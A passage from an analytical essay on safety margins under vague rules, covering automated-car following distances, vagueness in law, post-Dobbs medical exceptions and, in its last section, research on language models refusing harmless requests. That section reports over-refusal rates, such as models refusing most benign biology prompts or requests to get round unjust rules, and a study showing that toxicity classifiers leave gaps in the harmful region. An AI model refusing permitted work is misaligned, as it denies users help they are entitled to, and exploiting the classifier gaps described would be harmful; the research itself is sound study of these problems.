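If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the third term falls to 62.0 m and the gap falls from 83 m to about 21 m. This 62 m difference comes entirely from the assumption about how hard the rear car brakes. The other assumptions matter less. Halving the reaction time shortens the 83 m gap by about 14 m, and assuming that the front car can brake at 10 m/s² lengthens it by 11 m.

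The law's vagueness thus remains in the choice of parameters. An engineer can measure an automated car's reaction time and its braking on a dry track. But Koopman and colleagues list worn brakes, cold tyres, puddles and ice among the things that weaken braking on the road, and someone has to decide how severe a combination of these the figure should allow for. The front car's braking is even harder to set, because the rear car cannot know the state of the front car's tyres or brakes. Even if it could, it would still be unclear whether a careful driver has to allow for the hardest braking that is physically possible.

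Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness. A rear car that allowed for unlimited braking by the car ahead would have to treat that car as if it were standing still, and the following distance in the example would rise from 83 m to 139 m. They want regulators to set the parameters to "reasonable values", so someone must still interpret the legal term "reasonable" when choosing them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls safe driving "inherently cultural", noting, for example, that drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car.

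A wrong assumed value can cause a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps a 21 m gap because it assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car is accelerating when the front car starts to brake, it hits the front car with a speed difference of about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

The minimum gap needs its own margin because the sensors are imperfect. If the radar measures the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 29 m/s, the calculated gap in the example is 3.7 m too short.

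### Who sets the numbers

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), the standard lists the quantities an engineer must bound in common situations, such as following another car or approaching an intersection where a building hides other road users. When one car follows another, the engineer must bound the front car's braking. The bounds should cover whatever is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard gives the bounds as symbols, without numerical values.

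The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, adds that perception errors are out of scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The group has since published a guide to finding values, IEEE 3321-2024. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) criticises the standard for not prescribing how the automated car itself should behave and for not ensuring that two conforming cars are safe together. The collision at 11 m/s is an example, since a front car that can brake at 10 m/s² and a rear car that allows for braking of only 8 m/s² could both conform.

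A few regulations do contain numbers. The IEEE overview cites a German rule that lets automated vehicles assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes its values from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping: a reaction time of 0.75 s and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the automated car and 7 m/s² for the other car. The regulation uses these values in a different model, but in the RSS formula, with the same acceleration of 3 m/s², they give a gap of about 46 m at 30 m/s.

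Human drivers use simpler rules. Road authorities commonly recommend a two-second gap (*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, 2023), which is 60 m at this speed. The German rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, or 54 m. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how one group worked with legal experts to combine this rule of thumb with court interpretations of "sufficient distance".

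Engineers can also take the values from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) does this for the quantities in the IEEE standard. *SafeCast* (2025) infers braking limits and other RSS parameters from how nearby vehicles have recently moved, partly to make the car less cautious.

Engineers can base an automated car's following distance on recordings of human drivers instead of guessing, but the recordings show how people drive, which may not be safe. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and found that over half of the drivers kept strictly to a safe-distance rule, while the rest deviated from it to some extent. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found an average highway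 gap of 1.42 s, below the recommended 2 s. An engineer who matches the average driver's gap is therefore accepting common tailgating as the standard of care. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in them may be far below what cars can do.

### What long gaps do to traffic

Longer gaps leave room for fewer cars. If each car is 5 m long and all drive at 30 m/s with the same gap, the number that pass a point in an hour is 108,000 divided by the gap plus 5 m:

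| Rule for the gap at 30 m/s | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 4,100 |
| Average human driver, 1.42 s | 43 m | 2,300 |
| RSS with the UN values | 46 m | 2,100 |
| Half the speedometer reading | 54 m | 1,800 |
| Two seconds | 60 m | 1,700 |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 and front car at 8 | 83 m | 1,200 |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 and front car at 10 | 94 m | 1,100 |
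| RSS, front car treated as standing still | 139 m | 700 |

These figures are upper limits, because real traffic is never this regular. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's engineers suggest that their approach can prevent almost all car accidents without reducing the capacity of the roads. The table supports the claim about capacity only if a car can rely on strong brakes. With the cautious values, a motorway lane would carry about half as many cars as it does with average human drivers. Slowing down helps, as it did for the drone. Going from 30 m/s to 15 m/s shrinks the gap from 83 m to 28 m and raises the lane's capacity by a third, to about 1,600 cars an hour.

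A single set of values for all roads would have to be very cautious. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking and found that it ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m. The longest gap was for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. They propose dividing the conditions into small classes, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe gap for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which class it is in. *VLM-CASE* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images. It bases the car's assumed braking on the reported road surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and vanishes in perfect visibility.

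Long gaps also encourage other drivers to pull in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. Drivers cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 m ahead of a Waymo car and 9.57 m ahead of a human-driven car, and a difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit a car that never contests a gap, while others trust it to brake smoothly.

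Other figures are less alarming than the medians. Gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars than ahead of human-driven cars (9.1% against 14.4%), and in 91.4% of cases the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing at that moment. The two totals don't show which kind of car is cut in on more often, because the study compared one Waymo car per scene with all the human-driven cars around it.

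RSS could classify a typical cut-in as safe or dangerous, depending on the braking values used. The cars cutting in had a median speed of 51.7 km/h and were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car. At these speeds, the formula requires a gap of about 6 m if both cars brake at 8 m/s², but about 18 m if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s². A gap of 7.6 m is therefore safe under the first assumption and dangerous under the second. The parameters determine whether the Waymo car has to brake, and can also determine whether the other driver counts as having cut in recklessly.

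*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) simulates traffic in which many drivers take advantage of cautious automated cars. In the simulations, each cut-in forces the automated car to brake, the braking spreads backwards as a jam, and the road's capacity falls. The effect is worst when automated cars make up around 45% of traffic, because cautious cars and drivers who exploit them then meet most often. But Song assumes that human drivers are certain that automated cars will yield and that other human drivers will not, so the model shows the consequences of these cut-ins but not how common they are.

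Human drivers don't seem to learn caution from the automated vehicles around them. In the driving-simulator experiment reported in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers kept longer gaps on average when more of the trucks were automated, but this was because they were more often behind a truck, where people leave more room. They followed any given type of vehicle as closely as before.

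### Does the formula replace the norm?

A car that keeps to the formula can still drive carelessly, for example by staying 21 m behind a lorry whose load is coming loose or a driver who is weaving between lanes. A careful driver may also follow more closely than the formula allows, as when a queue moves off at a traffic light. If "safe distance" is defined as d, we can no longer call the first car's distance unsafe or the careful driver's distance safe. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) proposed something similar by recommending the RSS formula as the definition of "sufficient space" in draft European rules for automated cars.

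The usual reply is that a machine needs some precise replacement for a vague rule. The software will brake at one gap and not at another, whether or not anyone has written the rule down. If the rule is hidden in a neural network, a regulator cannot inspect it and a court cannot ask why the value was 8 and not 6. *SanDRA* (2025) found that traffic rules in a language model's instructions could be open to interpretation, so its system checks each of the model's driving decisions against a formal version of the rules.

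The reply shows that an auditable car needs an explicit formula, but not that a car which satisfies the formula has taken reasonable care. That depends partly on whether the formula is an admissible sharpening of the law, one that leaves the clear cases unchanged. At 30 m/s, a car covers a 21 m gap in 0.7 s. A human driver may need longer than that to react, so for a human this is plainly tailgating. A machine that reacts in 0.5 s and has good brakes may satisfy the words of the German rule, because it can stop in time. Whether 21 m is a clear breach depends on whether the clear cases are about distance or the ability to stop, which the drafters of the rule had no reason to separate.

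A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) formalises the German distance rule in two versions, with the help of legal experts. One version identifies cases that certainly satisfy the rule. The other identifies cases that certainly violate it, so it leaves out, for instance, convoys and speeds below 10 m/s. The cases in between stay undecided. A manufacturer could program its cars to stay within the first version while the police enforced only the second. This would leave a band like the one between the careful motorist and the careful officer with the radar.

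### Yielding at a merge

Some parts of careful driving have no equivalent of d. Suppose a car wants to join a motorway at 20 m/s ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. If both brake at 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 52 m. The merging car may leave only that gap, although the other car may then have to brake sharply for a moment. If we assume the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², the required gap is 114 m and its driver never has to brake hard. The parameter b_r was meant to describe the rear car's brakes, but here it also determines how much one driver may inconvenience another.

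In dense traffic where human drivers leave an average gap of 43 m, a merging car that waits for a gap of 114 m will wait indefinitely unless someone lets it in. The right-of-way rule in RSS requires a car to give way when another driver wrongly takes priority, because insisting on priority would cause a crash, but RSS does not require a car to slow down for one that is waiting to merge.

An engineer could try to measure courtesy by how much braking a manoeuvre forces on other drivers, which an established lane-change rule in Song's model is designed to minimise. But people also judge a driver by things that are harder to measure, such as how long the other car has been waiting and whether the car in front has already let a car in.

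A car can be too courteous as well as too rude. A driver who lets everybody in holds up the people behind, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers. Others may also cut in more if they learn that a car always yields. As with the robot in the narrow corridor, a larger margin from one limit leaves less room before the other, but the limits of courtesy are harder to measure than the width of a corridor.

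## How people keep away from vague legal rules

People who must obey a vague law may lose money, a job or their freedom if a court reads it differently from them, whereas an engineer who programs a car to drive considerately can pick a number and change it later. In the early 1960s, for example, teachers at the University of Washington had to swear that they would "promote respect for the flag and the institutions" of the country and the state, and that they were not "subversive persons". A false oath was perjury. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both oaths as too vague.

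The justices asked whether a professor would break the oaths by editing the manuscripts of Communist scholars, or by criticising the colours of the state flag. The state's lawyers called such readings fanciful. The Court conceded that they might be right, but neither side could answer its question: "Where does fanciful possibility end and intended coverage begin?"

### Steering wide

The Court reasoned that teachers who took the oaths seriously could avoid trouble only by keeping to what was "unquestionably safe". They would have to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than if its edge were clear.

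The justices borrowed this phrase from *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), a case about uncertain facts rather than vague law. California had refused a property-tax exemption to veterans who would not swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. The Court accepted for the sake of argument that the state could deny the exemption to people who did, but objected that the veterans had to prove they did not. Courts sometimes get the facts wrong, and more of these mistakes go against a person who bears the burden of proof, so that person has to stay further from the line.

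The police radar example shows how much the burden of proof matters. At a limit of 100 km/h, the officer needed a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% certain that a car was speeding. If the driver had to prove to the same standard that the car was not speeding, any reading above about 94 km/h would lead to a conviction. A careful driver would then have to go about 13 km/h slower under the same limit.

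The veterans were like the truck driver who is unsure of the truck's height, while the Washington teachers were like a driver who is unsure of the bridge's height. People respond to both kinds of uncertainty by keeping a margin, and the Court used the same words for both.

The Court counts this margin as a harm because the speech that people give up is lawful. A state could not directly forbid a professor to criticise the government, but an oath that makes the professor afraid to do so would have much the same effect. A language model does similar harm when it refuses harmless requests to avoid answering harmful ones. The Court also rejected the argument that fair-minded prosecutors would never bring the absurd cases, because teachers would still face the risk of prosecution. It would not wait for the Washington courts to clarify the 1931 oath, which they had not interpreted in over thirty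 years. Clarifying it would have taken many separate cases, and teachers would have stayed silent in the meantime.

Two justices dissented and would have let the state courts interpret the 1931 oath first. The majority also predicted what teachers would do by reasoning about a conscientious person, not by counting cancelled lectures.

Vague wording does not always make a law invalid. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court said that vague laws can trap innocent people, let police and juries decide cases by their own preferences, and discourage free speech. It still upheld an Illinois city's ban on wilfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, though it called the question close. The Court reasoned that language can never have "mathematical certainty" and that the ban applied only next to a school and during school hours. It also expected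 the Illinois courts to require actual or imminent disruption.

### Too much caution or too little

The Court assumed that uncertainty makes people more cautious. The economists Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that it can also make them less cautious. They made this argument in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), and then published an article on the same subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

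One of their examples is a railway whose trains throw sparks that set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway must take reasonable care, but nobody knows beforehand how much care a court will call reasonable. The railway pays for all the damage if the court finds that it took too little care, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the railway already takes the right amount of care, so that one more step would cost it £10 and prevent £10 of damage. The expected damage is £100, and the chance that a court finds the railway at fault is 50%. The £10 reduction in damage is worth £5 to the railway, because it would have paid for that damage only half the time. The step also makes a finding of fault less likely. If it lowers that chance by 2 percentage points, the railway saves another 2% of £100, or £2. The total of £7 is less than the £10 cost, so the railway has a reason to take less care than it should.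 If the step lowers the chance by 10 points, the total is £15 and the railway takes too much care.

In general, write L for the damage, L′ for the amount by which one more step reduces it, F for the chance of being found at fault and F′ for the amount by which the step reduces that chance. The railway takes too much care if

F′·L > (1 − F)·L′.

The left side is the benefit of being less likely to pay at all. The right side is the damage that the step prevents but the railway would not have paid for anyway. Calfee and Craswell show that people can take too much or too little care even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction around the right standard. People who dislike risk lean further towards caution.

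The railway's level of care depends heavily on the size of the penalty just past the line. If the railway had to pay only for the damage beyond what reasonable care would have caused, it would pay almost nothing for a slight breach. The left side of the formula would drop to zero, and the railway would always take too little care.

The cost-balancing rule from the low bridge has a large penalty at the line, so it can show both effects. Let each unit of margin cost c = 1 and a breach cost L = 50. Suppose that the line's position is normally distributed around its most likely value and that the person is unwilling to go past that value. With a spread (standard deviation) of 3 units, the best margin is about 5.8 units. With a spread of 30, the first unit of margin costs 1 but saves only about 0.67 in expected penalties, and every further unit saves less, so the best margin is zero.

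| Spread of the possible line | Best margin | Chance of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 9.3 | 6% |
| 12 | 12.1 | 16% |
| 18 | 8.2 | 33% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |

A little vagueness therefore makes this person stay well short of the line, while a lot of it makes the rule not worth following. With a spread of 30, someone without scruples would gain by going past the line's most likely position, because each step past it brings in 1 and adds at most 0.67 to the expected penalty.

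The turning point depends on the ratio of L to c. If the penalty is 500 instead of 50, the person facing a spread of 30 keeps a margin of about 58 units. L is high for a teacher who could lose a career over the oath and low for one who was about to leave anyway. The Court's prediction fits the first teacher, but the same vague rule may have little effect on the second, who is less likely to be the person the state wants to protect.

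Later writers have questioned how useful this theory is in practice. *Probabilistic Compliance* describes the theory's main result, that uncertainty can raise or lower compliance, as largely undeveloped, and argues that clearer law tends to make people more compliant. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large corporations with good lawyers lobby for clear rules and accept less favourable ones to get them. The numbers above show why. With a spread of 3, the person loses 5.8 units to the margin and another 1.3 to the remaining penalty risk, so a clear rule is better for them even if it is up to 7.1 units stricter than the likely line.

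### Waiting under a medical exception

Doctors in American states that ban most abortions have faced a vague legal line, where erring on either side can cause harm. Many bans allow abortion when the mother's life is in danger. *Abortion rights are health care rights*, a commentary that opposes the bans, asks how high and how imminent the risk of death must be, and whether a heart or lung condition with a 20% to 50% risk would qualify.

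The evidence mostly concerns women whose waters break before 22 weeks of pregnancy, too early for the baby to survive outside the womb. Doctors can end the pregnancy immediately or wait and watch for infection, bleeding or the start of labour. From September 2021, a Texas law known as SB8 let private citizens sue anyone who performed an abortion after a heartbeat was detectable, except in a medical emergency. A review, *Slow Harm After Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, cites a study of two Texas hospitals under this law. Doctors there waited, and 57% of the women had serious complications, compared with 33% of women who ended their pregnancies immediately in states without such a law.

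Acting immediately was not safe either, as the 33% shows. The study was small, with 28 patients, so chance alone could put the true Texas figure anywhere between about 39% and 73%. The two groups also came from different hospitals in different states. The comparison measures the effect of waiting, whatever caused it, so a clear law that told doctors to wait would have produced the same complications.

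Wisconsin provides better evidence about vagueness, because doctors at different hospitals there faced the same law. After the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in *Dobbs* in 2022, an 1849 statute appeared to allow abortion only to save the mother's life. *Experiences of Obstetrician-Gynecologists Providing Pregnancy Care After Dobbs* reports interviews with obstetricians, some of whom worked at hospitals that still offered all the standard options when waters broke early, and others at hospitals that considered this too risky. One described having to wait until a patient became infected or started to haemorrhage. In 2025 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that later laws had replaced the 1849 ban, so according to the court, the more cautious hospitals had kept a margin from a ban that was no longer in force.

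Neither interviews nor the individual cases in the review can show how common such delays were. Clinicians reported these cases because something had gone wrong. In one, a woman whose waters broke at 16 to 18 weeks went home without an abortion and returned with sepsis that needed intensive care.

Researchers have tried to get firmer evidence by comparing the same hospitals before and after a law. Ghafir, Fahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Frequency and Severity of Complications after Previable PROM in Texas*, designed a study that counts intensive care admissions, transfusions and sepsis cases at three hospitals from January 2018 to March 2023. But other things changed in those years, including the start of a pandemic. Vincent, Waites and colleagues (2026), in *The Frequency and Severity of Complications After Previable PROM in Colorado*, make a similar comparison in a state that protects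 access to abortion, which helps separate the effect of a ban from other changes. They write that earlier studies found more complications after restrictive laws, and they attribute delays in care to doctors' confusion about what the laws allowed. Results from a single hospital may also be unrepresentative. Nambiar, Duryea and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal Morbidity With Expectant Management of Life-Limiting Fetal Conditions*, studied a Dallas institution where most patients had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

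Supporters of the laws, including Bryan Hughes, the Texas state senator who wrote SB8, reply that the exceptions were clear and that hospitals and their lawyers misread them. In May 2024 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that doctors did not have to wait until a woman was about to die, and that in a prosecution the state would have to prove that no reasonable doctor would have judged her life to be in danger. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill by Hughes stating that the danger need not be imminent. Critics answer that doctors would not have needed the bill if the wording had been clear.

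Both sides could be partly right, and the doctors in 2021 had to decide without the ruling or the bill. Their position also differed from the teachers' because much of the harm from waiting fell on someone else. A doctor who acted too early risked a lawsuit or, under later laws, prison and the loss of a licence, while waiting too long put the patient's health at risk. Doctors care about their patients and can be sued for negligence, but suppose that a hospital's lawyers felt only a tenth of the harm from waiting. In the cost-balancing rule, c falls from 1 to 0.1, and with a spread of 30 the best margin rises from zero to about 58 units. A penalty of 500 gives the same margin because only the ratio of the penalty to c matters. A hospital may keep too large a margin because patients bear most of the harm from waiting, whereas the haulier at the low bridge kept too small a one because the railway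 paid for most strikes.

### Safe harbours and bright lines

Lawmakers can reduce these margins by creating a safe harbour, a precisely described area of conduct that officials promise to treat as lawful. The vague rule still applies to all other conduct.

Officials sometimes create a safe harbor by assuring people that what they are doing is legal. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the law prohibited demonstrations "near" a courthouse, and city police chiefs had in effect told demonstrators that the place where they stood was not "near" it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that convicting their leader afterwards would be a kind of entrapment. Such an assurance helps the people who asked for it, but not others who stayed at home because they weren't sure what "near" meant.

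How much a safe harbour helps depends on where it starts. The person with a spread of 3 keeps a margin of 5.8 units and bears a total cost of 7.1. If the harbour starts 4 units back from the most likely line, the person moves up to its edge and is better off. If it starts 8 units back, using it would raise the total cost above 7.1, so the person ignores it. Officials also give something up when the harbour starts 4 units back, because there is about a 9% chance that the true line lies even further back, and they have then promised not to punish conduct that a court would have condemned.

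A safe harbour can also make people more cautious. With a spread of 30, the person who stopped at the most likely position of the line and faced an even chance of a penalty of 50 would rather move back 20 units to be sure of avoiding it. Conduct between the harbour and the line remains legally uncertain, and people may abandon it altogether once they have a safe alternative. This would be a loss if much of that conduct was acceptable.

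Lawmakers can also replace the vague rule with a bright line, an exact limit that anyone can check. Besides its noise rule, Rockford had an ordinance that prohibited demonstrations within 150 feet of a school during school hours and for half an hour before and after. Richard Grayned and about 200 others marched on a pavement about 100 feet from the building. Defence witnesses said the marchers were silent and prosecution witnesses said they disrupted lessons, but they broke this rule either way. A crowd with loudspeakers 160 feet away would not have broken it.

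A city can draw such a line far from a school or close to it. A distant line prohibits many quiet protests, and the Court would call it overbroad even if the wording is exact. A close line, say at 30 feet, catches only protests that would almost certainly disturb the school. People no longer need to stay well outside it, but the city gives up the power to stop a noisy crowd at 40 feet, and anyone who wants to cause trouble knows exactly where to stand. The Court struck down Rockford's line for a different reason, which was that it exempted peaceful picketing in labour disputes and so treated protesters unequally.

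Courts can also shift a vague standard by demanding more or less care in general. Calfee and Craswell find that people usually adjust their care in the same direction, but by less than the standard moves. A court that wants people to take 10 more units of care would therefore have to raise the standard by more than 10 units.

### A fence around a commandment

Jewish law has a much older practice of setting one exact limit short of another. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, opens with the question of when a person must recite the evening Shema, a declaration of faith taken from the Bible. The sages set the deadline at midnight, and Rabban Gamaliel set it at dawn. When his sons came home late from a wedding feast and told him that they had not yet recited it, he replied that they were still obliged to if dawn had not broken. He explained that the sages agreed the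 obligation lasted until dawn and had said midnight "to keep a person far from transgression".

Rabbis call such a rule a fence. According to the Talmud, the later commentary on the Mishnah, this one guards against the case of a man who comes home from the fields in the evening, decides to eat, drink and sleep a little before reciting the Shema, and then sleeps through the night. The sages worried more about tired people falling asleep than about the exact moment of dawn, and a margin of several hours suits that kind of error better than one of a few minutes.

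The sages also distinguished the fence from the law it protected. Someone who recited the Shema at two in the morning had missed the sages' deadline but still fulfilled the commandment, so Gamaliel's sons had a reason to recite it when they got home. If they had believed midnight was the real limit, they might have gone to bed without reciting it. The drone rules are similar, since a drone that has entered the contingency volume can still come back.

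Fences become more restrictive if later authorities keep adding them. Someone worried about missing a midnight deadline could set an earlier one at ten o'clock, and someone worried about missing that could set another at eight. The Talmud has a general rule against making a decree to protect another decree, though the rabbis sometimes avoided it by arguing that two restrictions were really one.

Modern institutions have no such rule. A hospital's lawyers may advise stopping short of what a statute seems to allow, a head of department may set a policy stricter than the lawyers' advice, and a doctor on the night shift may be more cautious than the policy. If each of them adds a margin of 5.8 units, the patient's care ends up about 17 units from the likely legal line. If all three are worried about the same vague phrase, a single margin of 5.8 units is enough.

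## Language models that refuse harmless requests

The developer of a language model has to apply a vague rule, roughly that the model should not help anyone do harm, to everyone who types a request, whereas a hospital's lawyers interpret a vague statute for only a few hundred doctors. Helping someone poison a neighbour clearly breaks the rule, and giving someone a bread recipe clearly does not. It is harder to decide whether the model should answer a shopkeeper who asks how shoplifters work, because a shoplifter could send the same words.

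Developers keep a safety margin by training the model to refuse when it is unsure whether a request is harmful. The model then refuses some acceptable requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Users lose legitimate help, much as people who fear a vague law give up lawful speech, except that the developer chooses the margin instead of the users.

### How a model becomes too cautious

Part of the margin comes from training. After a model learns to continue text, developers train it on examples of good answers, including refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about the same elections. They generated about 40,000 manipulative requests, prompted the model to write refusals, and trained it on those refusals.

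The model's refusal rate for manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%. The training data contained neither refusals of such questions nor answers to them, so nothing in it showed where refusing should stop.

The rest of the margin comes from classifiers. Many developers run a separate program that scores each request or answer for harmfulness and blocks anything above a threshold, so they can widen the margin by lowering the threshold. The cost-balancing rule from the low bridge shows how far to lower it. Suppose that harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that a share p of all requests is harmful. Refusing a harmless request costs c, and answering a harmful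 one costs L. The best threshold t is where a small shift adds as much to one cost as it saves on the other:

L·p·f₁(t) = c·(1 − p)·f₀(t).

Here f₁ and f₀ are the density curves of the harmful and harmless scores. With one harmful request in a thousand, the solution gives these error rates:

| Gap d between the average scores | Harmless refused, L = 1,000c | Harmful answered, L = 1,000c | Harmless refused, L = 10,000c | Harmful answered, L = 10,000c |
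|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.44% | 0.04% |

A developer who is very worried about harm and has the weakest classifier should refuse more than half of all harmless requests. If the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests twice as well, an equally worried developer should refuse only 8% of the harmless ones. As in the bridge example, better measurement helps more than agreement about the stakes.

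A threshold that suits one group of users may not suit another. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three models in 23 languages and found that the models' internal harmfulness scores are lower in languages with little text on the web, such as Khmer and Yoruba. A threshold chosen for English therefore leaves a smaller margin in those languages, so developers have to move it.

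### Counting mistaken refusals

Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced the first widely used test of over-refusal, XSTest, in 2023. It contains 250 safe questions that share words or topics with unsafe ones. One is a request for Harry Potter's criminal history. López-Ávila and colleagues used XSTest to measure the rise from 2% to 74%. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 safe prompts that seem toxic. According to *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), OR-Bench's developers compared 32 models and found that those that refused more of the unsafe prompts usually refused more of the safe ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate.

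One would expect this correlation if the models differed mainly in their refusal thresholds. Lowering the threshold reduces harmful answers but increases mistaken refusals. A better classifier reduces both errors, so the correlation does not show that reducing one must always increase the other.

Some recent models still often refuse harmless requests in sensitive fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 benign prompts about biological research, each given to the models five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. With only 12 different prompts, these rates are weak evidence about biology questions in general. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of the benchmark's prompts, benign or not. A test made up only of harmless prompts would rank those two first, although a model that refuses nothing has no safety margin.

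Pattison and colleagues studied a kind of over-refusal that XSTest cannot detect, using 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In about 210 of them, the rule is fair and a model should refuse. In the others, the rule doesn't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. These requests involve actually breaking a rule, rather than only sounding bad. The researchers used a language model to remove cases from this second group where a reasonable person could defend the rule, then reviewed the dataset themselves. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of the requests to get round rules that don't deserve obedience.

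The responses discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, so the models often refused despite having identified the reason to help. If the researchers are right that these are clear cases, the models' safety margin extends far beyond borderline ones. But another language model wrote the cases, and a third judged the responses. Someone who breaks an unjust rule may also be punished, which a cautious adviser might reasonably consider.

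### Does a request have a distance from the boundary?

Nobody has found a unit that measures how far a request is from a harmful one, as centimetres measure a truck's clearance under a bridge. Counting the words that differ is unreliable. "How do I stop people stealing from shops?" is only a few words away from "How do I steal from shops?", yet a shopkeeper could change every word of the first question without changing what it asks.

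*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes an obstacle to proving anything about safety classifiers. Engineers who verify an image classifier can check every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one, because such images look alike. Text has no comparable measure of closeness, so the researchers measured distance inside the model, where each text becomes a long list of numbers called a hidden state.

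*Geometry-Lite* (2026) calculates a margin from a prompt's hidden state. It takes the distance to the average of the unsafe examples and subtracts the distance to the average of the safe ones, so a positive margin means that the prompt lies closer to the safe examples. Unlike a truck's clearance under a bridge, which does not depend on other trucks, this margin depends on which examples somebody labelled, and the same prompt would have a different margin with different examples.

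Kezins and colleagues looked for gaps in three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. They recorded the hidden states of 10,000 toxic prompts, drew a box around them, and checked whether each classifier would flag every point in the box. A classifier's score rises with a weighted sum of the coordinates, so they only had to check the corner where each coordinate has the value that lowers the score most. All three classifiers labelled that corner harmless. They got the same result with several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

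This test is very strict because it adds up worst cases as EASA's formula for drones does, but over thousands of terms. The hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models, has 4,096 coordinates. If each could lower the score by one unit, the score at the worst corner would be 4,096 units lower, while independent errors of one unit each would typically combine to √4,096 = 64 units. The corner may not correspond to any text, and the researchers note that they cannot turn it back into a prompt. The box can also be too small. For Llama, it contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that the researchers had held back for testing.

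In their second, statistical test, they fitted bell-shaped clusters to the hidden states and calculated how much of the harmful region each classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two error rates, the classifier based on GPT-2 covered 90%, Llama 80% and BERT, an older model, 55%. Lowering the threshold to the lowest score of any harmful prompt in the evaluation set raised BERT's coverage to 100% but hardly changed the coverage of the other two. A wider margin therefore helps BERT a lot, though it also causes more mistaken refusals. The balanced threshold already includes a judgement about the stakes, because it gives the same weight to missing 1% of the harmful prompts as to refusing 1% of the harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, this treats a harmful answer as about a thousand times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

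### Another wording, another answer

A score that measured distance from harm should stay about the same when someone rewords a request. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this on about 10,000 prompts, which they made by generating five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts from existing tests. Models often accepted one wording and refused another. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and calculated an index of how differently the model had processed the refused and accepted prompts.

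Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, so they would look equally cautious on an ordinary test. But 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions on the index, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's. The index may not measure contradiction, because it rises with how differently the model processes two prompts, and refusing only one of two prompts seems more inconsistent when they are nearly identical.

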